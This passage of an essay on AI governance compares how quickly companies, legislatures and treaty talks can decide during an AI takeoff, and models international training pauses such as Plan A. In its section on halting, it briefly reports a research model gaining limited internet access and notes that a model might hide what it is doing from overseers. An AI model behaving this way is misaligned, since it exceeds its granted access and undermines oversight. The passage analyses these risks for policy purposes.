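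American states have moved faster with narrower laws. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, the governor signed it that December, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, 22 months after its introduction. It requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California's similar law took about 12 months, or 23 counting from an earlier bill that the governor vetoed.

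The UN talks on autonomous weapons took 13 years to reach a mandate to develop rules. In November 2013, countries agreed to discuss the subject. In November 2026, they promised to develop rules within two years but left open whether these would be legally binding, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The forum decides by consensus, so a few objectors can delay a decision.

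Even with a mandate, diplomats spend little of the available time negotiating. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a draft timetable with 30 negotiating days over two years, 15 in 2027 and 15 in 2028. Delegations also consult their governments between sessions, but the calendar would leave room to go faster if governments wanted to.

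### Why stopping is quicker than settling

On September 20, 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company resumed this work on October 1. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

Those 35 seconds cover only the last part of the response. Somebody must first notice the problem and decide to give the order, and noticing could be the slowest step if the model hides what it is doing. But OpenAI could act within days because its management alone controlled the machines and didn't need anyone else to agree on what to do next. If the stop was a mistake, the company lost 11 days of work.

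A president can act almost as fast. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023 without waiting for Congress, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A successor can usually undo, without anyone else's agreement, an arrangement that one person could make alone, whereas a lasting arrangement needs the consent of people who would otherwise overturn it.

The prospect of a lasting agreement can itself slow negotiations. Suppose an agreement would produce benefits of 100 a year, split equally between two sides if they sign today. One side believes that it can get 55 a year by holding out for a year. If the agreement ends on a fixed date T years from now, that side would receive:

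- 50 × T if it signs today
- 55 × (T − 1) if it holds out

Holding out is worthwhile only if the agreement will last more than 11 years. A government might therefore sign a five-year agreement at once but argue for years over a permanent one. The calculation leaves out the risk that talks collapse, which is a reason to sign sooner.

*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) examined a random sample of agreements on many subjects and found that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. Governments may choose end dates more often for easy subjects, which could explain part of the gap. Even so, negotiators would have an unusually strong reason to hold out for better terms if an agreement could lock in the division of power or territory.

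### Decisions in an emergency

Institutions can respond much faster in a crisis. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy learned on October 16, 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and he announced a naval blockade six days later. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles on October 28.

On the first of those six days, Kennedy and most of his advisers leaned towards bombing the missile sites, but they came to prefer a blockade, which gave both sides room to step back. That change supports Robert Kennedy's view that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. Even after six days, the advisers didn't know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion.

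The speed also depended on keeping most people out of the decision. A small group of advisers did most of the deliberating, and congressional leaders learned of the plan about two hours before Kennedy announced it on television. He then helped end the crisis by promising to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, which he kept secret from the public and most of his advisers. Such secrecy is easier to justify for a blockade, which a president can lift, than for an arrangement that would bind later governments.

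The crisis also helped produce a lasting agreement. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty about nine months later, after five years of intermittent talks. But they left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. Countries didn't adopt a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it still isn't in force. Urgency seems to have helped governments settle what they already nearly agreed on, but not their hardest dispute.

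Bennett finds that nearly all successful arms control treaties followed a disaster or an urgent threat, but that diplomats often already had a text or technical plans ready. A crisis in AI might likewise produce a quick agreement only if negotiators had already worked out definitions and inspection methods.

Emergencies also help people who want to entrench themselves. Ginsburg and colleagues estimate that about half of new constitutions appear within three years of a war, coup, economic crisis or similar upheaval. Romania's government published a new constitution on February 21, 1938, and held a referendum three days later, which left opponents almost no time to organise. Voting was oral and took place under a state of siege.

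A constitution written quickly need not be a bad one, however. American occupation officials drafted the basic form of Japan's 1946 constitution in little more than a week, the whole process took eight months, and Japan has never amended the result. Public involvement is associated with longer-lived constitutions in democracies, but Ugandans who took part in writing theirs were no more likely to support it than those who hadn't. Haste is probably most dangerous when the people who demand it also gain power from the outcome.

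### What AI advice could speed up

The political theorist Jon Elster compares a good constitution-making process to an hourglass, with broad public participation at the start, private bargaining by a small group in the middle, and a public vote at the end. AI could speed up the middle stage considerably. Brazilians sent 64,000 proposals to the assembly that wrote their 1988 constitution, which runs to more than 40,000 words. A language model could now sort those proposals in a day and check the draft for contradictions.

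Rivals who disagree about which of them is likely to win would have less to argue about if they both trusted the same forecast. AI negotiators could also test thousands of possible deals to find ones that both sides prefer to no deal. But better advice could also slow a deal by showing a government how much it would gain from holding out.

Even if drafting and bargaining were faster, a treaty would still have to wait for ratification, when countries approve it under their own laws. KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* lists 21 agreements, mostly on subjects other than intellectual property, that took a median of about 22 months and a mean of 41 to come into force after countries had agreed on the text. If negotiations take 28 months, the average for regional trade agreements, and entry into force takes another 22, the total is 50 months. If AI made the negotiations five times as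 fast, the total would fall to about 28 months, and even with instant negotiations it would be 22.

A better text might not speed ratification much. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements for features that might explain why states sign but don't ratify. They found no significant relationship between ratification and the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of dispute rules, or whether an agreement had two parties or many. They concluded that domestic politics probably matters most. In the United States, for example, two thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty. AI could help a government find concessions that win over opponents, but somebody would still have to accept the resulting losses.

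Elections are slow because voters need time to hear the opposition and argue. A British general election takes 25 working days from the dissolution of Parliament. If an AI system summarised the choice for voters in an hour, whoever designed the summary would have a great deal of influence over the result.

Trust also takes time, because governments have to watch what a rival does to learn whether it keeps its promises. AI could shorten that process by inspecting data centres continuously, but each side would first have to trust the AI inspector, which the other side might have built. Officials also need enough expertise to judge the advice they get, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that some institutions struggle to build that expertise.

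### What fits in 18 months, three years and ten years

Takeoffs of 18 months, three years and ten years all fall within the range of forecasts. The table shows how many times in succession institutions could complete each kind of decision if they started on the first day of the takeoff and moved at past speeds:

| Decision | Time | 18 months | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company halts its own systems | Days | Many | Many | Many |
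| National constitution (median) | 10 months | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act, to taking effect | 22 months | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Regional trade agreement, talks only (mean) | 28 months | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, to force | 68 months | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Act, to its first high-risk duties | 79 months | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Autonomous weapons talks, to a mandate for rules | 13 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |

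An 18-month takeoff leaves time for company decisions, executive orders, emergency measures and the quickest laws. A new constitution might also be possible, though probably with limited public involvement. In three years, a state could pass an ordinary law and two countries could negotiate an agreement, but they would have little time to see how these worked and revise them. Ten years would allow several rounds of legislation and many treaties, though perhaps still not a binding agreement that needed every major power's consent.

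If AI halved all of these times, the New York law and the trade talks would also fit in 18 months. The European duties would take nearly 40 months, which is still longer than a three-year takeoff.

An AI agreement between the United States and China might take longer than the trade average suggests. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* estimates that the two countries would sign one about four years after both became seriously alarmed about AI, with a 90 per cent range of two to eight years. This is one forecaster's judgement, adjusted from five sets of past cases, and it applies only if the two governments negotiate seriously and no catastrophe comes first. If an agreement took four years, both countries would need to be seriously alarmed two and a half years before an 18-month takeoff began in order to sign by the end of it.

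Institutions can also do the slow part of a decision in advance. A legislature could spend two years deciding when an agency may halt a training run, and the agency could then act within days. The same power could help a government suppress its rivals, so the legislature would also need to decide who could challenge an order and when the power would expire.

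## Whether pauses and temporary agreements can lengthen the time for decisions

If institutions can't decide quickly enough, people could try to slow the takeoff. Its speed depends on the technology, but also on how many chips companies can buy, what they are allowed to train and how hard their rivals are competing. OpenAI could pause its training in 2026 without anyone else's agreement, but a pause long enough to pass a law or conclude a treaty would require rival countries to stop as well. Each country would want proof that the others had stopped.

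### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for such a pause is Plan A, which AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out in July 2026. It is a recommendation in the form of a scenario. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China delay it by ten years:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The two countries agree not to race to superintelligence |
| Early 2030s | They raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same rate |
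| 2035 | They pause at the level of top human experts |
| 2040 | They restart |

Under the plan, each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies would publish their research methods. The pause could continue indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo about the plan. The people who proposed the plan put the chance that something like it will happen at 5 to 20 per cent.

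The pause comes late because the plan relies on expert-level AI to do most of the alignment research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives several reasons not to spread the work over fifty years. Arms control agreements often collapse, as the Iran nuclear deal did after barely two years. Inspectors might miss about 1.5 per cent of existing chips, and a secret project could use these to build a dangerous system in somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train such a system on easily hidden equipment.

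In *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a member of the team reports a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If that risk were the same every year, the chance of lasting would be about 71 per cent for a five-year pause and slightly less than even for the whole agreement, which runs from 2029 to 2040.

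The same post argues that the length of a slowdown matters less than how people use it. It puts the chance of a great future at 95 per cent after a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50 per cent after ten years of crude limits on computing power, and 20 per cent with no slowdown. These are personal guesses by someone who helped to design the plan. But the reasoning is sound, because if a pause comes too early, researchers could spend it on the safety of a type of AI that nobody goes on to build.

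### How long both sides would keep a pause

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models when two rivals would voluntarily keep such an agreement. One country is six months ahead. Both stop capability research, continue safety research and pay for monitoring. The danger is that one of them cheats:

1. The follower secretly restarts its capability research while the leader stays paused.
2. The leader has until the follower catches up to discover this and respond.
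3. If monitoring reveals the breach in time, the leader restarts and the two countries race.
4. If it doesn't, the follower overtakes the leader and gains the advantage.

At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to close the six-month gap. About 81 per cent of its progress had come from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as it gets closer, so the last part of the gap takes much longer to close than the first.

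The time to respond shrinks because computing power keeps doubling every six months, even though neither country is allowed to use it for capability research. Research speed again rises with the square root of computing power, so a secret project that starts a year into the pause can do its own research twice as fast as one that starts when the pause does. The visible gap between the countries hasn't changed after that year, but the follower could now close it in 8.6 months.

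Whether cheating pays depends on the values that Gan assigns to each outcome. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country before monitoring costs, successful cheating 3.2 and a race 1.0. If p is the chance of catching a cheat in time, cheating doesn't pay when:

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5

This requires p to be at least 32 per cent. Monitoring doesn't have to be nearly certain to catch a cheat, but keeping the same chance of success in a shorter time takes more of it. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring:

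| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Can cooperation continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the follower could catch up in 6.9 months. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring, although they planned a 36-month pause.

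An agreement can last longer if it also commits both countries to the same verified safety research. In Gan's example, this reduces the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent. That makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting, which moves the limit to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8. By then, the planned pause would end before a cheat could catch up.

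Other changes shorten or prevent the agreement. The limit falls to month 10.9 if either the leader needs two months to restart or computing power doubles every three months. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree. They also never agree if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, because the follower could then close the six-month gap in 4.4 months.

The length of the takeoff barely affects the limit, which moves only from month 18.9 to 19.1 when Gan doubles the takeoff to 36 months in the appendix. This is largely because the set-up keeps the follower six months behind and 12 months from catching up. However, the pause does less good in the slower takeoff. After a 36-month pause, the risk of catastrophe is 10.3 per cent in the 36-month takeoff, compared with 2.3 per cent in the 18-month takeoff.

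These dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the national values and monitoring costs without evidence to estimate them. The model also counts being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. If the decisive event were instead being first to surpass human scientists in every domain, the follower wouldn't gain by cheating, because the leader would still reach that point first after its scheduled restart. Cooperation also requires each country to believe that the other would restart after a breach. If a race carried the 80 per cent risk of catastrophe that Gan's takeoff scenario implies, the leader would at first rather let the follower advance than race, so cooperation could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

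Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, far longer than cooperation lasts in Gan's main result, but the plan also slows the growth of computing power. Plan A projects growth of roughly 1.3- to 2-fold a year from 2034, or a doubling about every 18 months at the middle of that range. At that rate, cooperation would last roughly five years under Gan's equations. The plan also brings China much closer to the United States in computing power and algorithms, which would shorten that time. Cheap monitoring would therefore matter at least as much as the treaty's duration.

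### Temporary commitments and short pauses

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Its members started negotiating permanent terms after five years, and these came into force four years later. MacAskill thinks temporary terms are especially useful for questions where nobody yet knows the right answer, such as what rights AI systems should have or who may use resources in space.

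A 20-year expiry date would come too late to help in an 18-month takeoff. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. A law that expires when the world's computing power has quadrupled would last four years if computing power doubles every two years, and one year if it doubles every six months. But a legislature that needs 18 months to write a replacement would miss the one-year deadline, and would have to choose between an automatic extension and no law.

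MacAskill also suggests ways to slow the takeoff directly. A country with a clear lead could give up some of that lead by keeping people involved in AI research, or by not letting companies pool their computing power, since pooling would roughly triple the amount available for the largest training runs. Two rivals could each limit how many chips or power stations they build every year. These limits are easier to check than limits on software, so they would probably slow the impact takeoff more reliably than the capability takeoff. He thinks leaders might accept them because an economy that doubled every six months could threaten their position, though each side would still be tempted to speed up in secret.

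A long pause could also start as a short one. MacAskill gives the example of a leading country that stops for a month, finds it needs more time, and extends the pause by another month, then by several. This is a helpful form of lock-in escape velocity, and the pause is more likely to last if each extension is longer than the one before. Suppose each vote to extend has a 90 per cent chance of passing. After the first month, a pause extended one month at a time needs 14 successful votes to last 15 months, which gives it a 23 per cent chance. If the extensions last two, four and eight months, it needs only three and has a 73 per cent chance.

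In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Toby Ord preferred a moratorium to a pause. A pause implies that development will restart automatically, while a moratorium continues until society decides to end it. This default could matter a great deal when governments disagree, because those who favor it only have to block a decision to change it. A one-month pause is much easier to agree on than a moratorium, although people who want rapid progress may resist even a month if they expect it to be extended.

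### A faster takeoff after the pause

A long pause could leave a very large compute overhang, making the later takeoff much faster. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates that computing power under Plan A would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project expects each tenfold increase to make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would otherwise have lasted a year would take about two weeks if the agreement broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

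Gan's assumption about computing power gives smaller speed-ups, of 10 and 100 times instead of 25 and 625. The explosion would then last about five weeks or four days, still too short for any government to make a considered decision. An older post, *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, reaches a similar conclusion about pauses that hold back software while spending on chips continues, though several of its inputs are arbitrary.

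Stored algorithms add to the problem. Under Plan A, companies publish new methods even when the rules forbid anyone to use them, so a country that broke the agreement could adopt years of banned improvements at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to try this. If a shortage of computing power would have prevented an intelligence explosion in the 2020s, the pause could create the danger of one later.

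Plan A responds by making the extra computing power easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. If the agreement failed, each side could destroy the other's centres, leaving both with smaller stocks of computing power, in the same balance as before the deal. Forethought doubts that governments would go through with this. They might have only days to detect a breach, and they would also have to destroy factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear powers from attacking could also deter a government from enforcing the agreement.

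A larger stock of chips can also free computing power for safety. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan shows that a laboratory that starts a year late, with four times as much computing power, can follow its original path using an eighth of that power instead of half. It can devote the three eighths this frees to safety. But somebody has to hold the laboratory to that eighth, so this reply works for a planned restart but not for the collapse that Forethought fears.

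Forethought leans towards the opposite arrangement, in which countries stop building chips and let software improve slowly. Governments could allow more chips later if needed, but would find it very hard to destroy chips the economy had come to depend on. The main drawbacks are that better algorithms leak to secret projects and that systems improved this way may reason in forms people can't read. In a full pause, a fixed stock of chips would also keep the response time in Gan's model from shrinking. That is a strong argument for limiting chips early, before anyone knows whether the threat to destroy them is believable.

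### The cost of waiting

Delay also has a price for people who are alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 310 million in five years, and superintelligence might be able to prevent many of those deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that superintelligent medicine could raise this to 1,400. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now increases life expectancy when:

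(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. But the calculation compares launching now with never launching. When people can wait while safety improves, Bostrom usually finds that the best delay is no more than a few years. He often favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full use, because researchers would learn fastest in the first weeks or months with the real system. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

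Bostrom's 40 years imply that about 2.5 per cent of people die each year. Roughly, another year of waiting therefore helps people now alive only if it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than 2.5 per cent of its current level, for example from 80 to 82 per cent. Gan's scenario can be put to this test:

| Length of joint pause | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Improvement from the last year |
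|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | – |
| 12 months | 73% | More than threefold |
| 24 months | 93.3% | 28% |
| 36 months | 97.7% | 4.7% |
| 48 months | 98.5% | 0.8% |

On these numbers, people now alive should want a pause of about three years rather than four. The result combines two sets of invented figures and assumes that the first country to complete its takeoff ends the danger from the other country. Without that assumption, a 24-month pause still leaves a 79 per cent risk of catastrophe.

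Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, and says in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that other important factors would affect the best launch date overall. His basic calculation also has only two outcomes, a successful launch or universal death, so it omits the possibility of a lasting dictatorship. People who expected to live under one for 1,400 years would have good reason to wait for better safeguards.

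A pause needn't stop medical progress. In Plan A, expert-level AI works on diseases throughout the pause. Bostrom agrees that lower death rates would make waiting less harmful, but he expects clinical trials to delay most of the gains.

### Who controls the pause

Whoever enforces a pause decides who may train powerful AI, so Hanson's warning about emergency committees also applies to pauses. MacAskill sees a strong risk that plans built around a single leading country or project would produce one extremely powerful body. He prefers plans that divide power among several companies, a coalition of democracies or all countries.

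Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies, and open research lets other countries check and compare the rules. More companies would also reach the frontier, so no single one could dominate. Having no global regulator is a good answer to the fear of one all-powerful agency, but the plan leaves the two largest powers in charge. Astral Codex Ten describes the other countries as observers who don't really vote.

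The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedures for making decisions. The plan explains how the two governments could watch each other's data centres and destroy them, but not how they would settle a disagreement. If one wanted to restart in 2040 and the other didn't, each could only give way or break the agreement.

The end of the pause could cause a lock-in. Once people are very sure that AI systems are aligned, perhaps around 2040, the plan gives those systems final control over matters such as nuclear weapons so they can block a coup. Human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. The arrangement would protect against a dictator, but somebody would first have to define a coup, and later governments might be unable to change that definition.

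Expiry dates only partly protect against abuse by the body that enforces a pause. If the body's mandate and the pause end on the same day, legislators who fear a race may renew the mandate even if the body has abused its power. Governments could instead keep the pause in force until they vote to end it, while setting fixed expiry dates for the body's powers and its leaders' terms. Courts or legislatures would still need enough independent expertise to refuse a renewal.

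### Which windows a pause changes

A pause in AI development lengthens the windows for decisions that can only be made before AI advances past the level at which it was paused. These decisions include who may command superintelligence, what values it should have and how countries will divide resources in space. During a five-year pause, an institution that takes 18 months to respond could make three such decisions in succession. The pause would also include at least one US presidential election.

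A pause gives no extra time for questions that existing AI already raises. In Plan A, output grows by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, and only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37. Rules on jobs, policing and robots would be just as urgent, and people could keep losing influence to AI systems that stay at the permitted level. A pause also cannot reopen a window that has already closed, for example because somebody has released a dangerous model.

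A pause also opens a new window for deciding how it will end. Governments would have to agree who can authorise a restart, what evidence of safety to require and how to share the benefits. This window closes when development restarts or the agreement collapses, which could be well before the planned end date. The best time to negotiate these terms is therefore early in the pause, while anyone who cheated would still need many months to catch up and neither side could be confident of winning a race.
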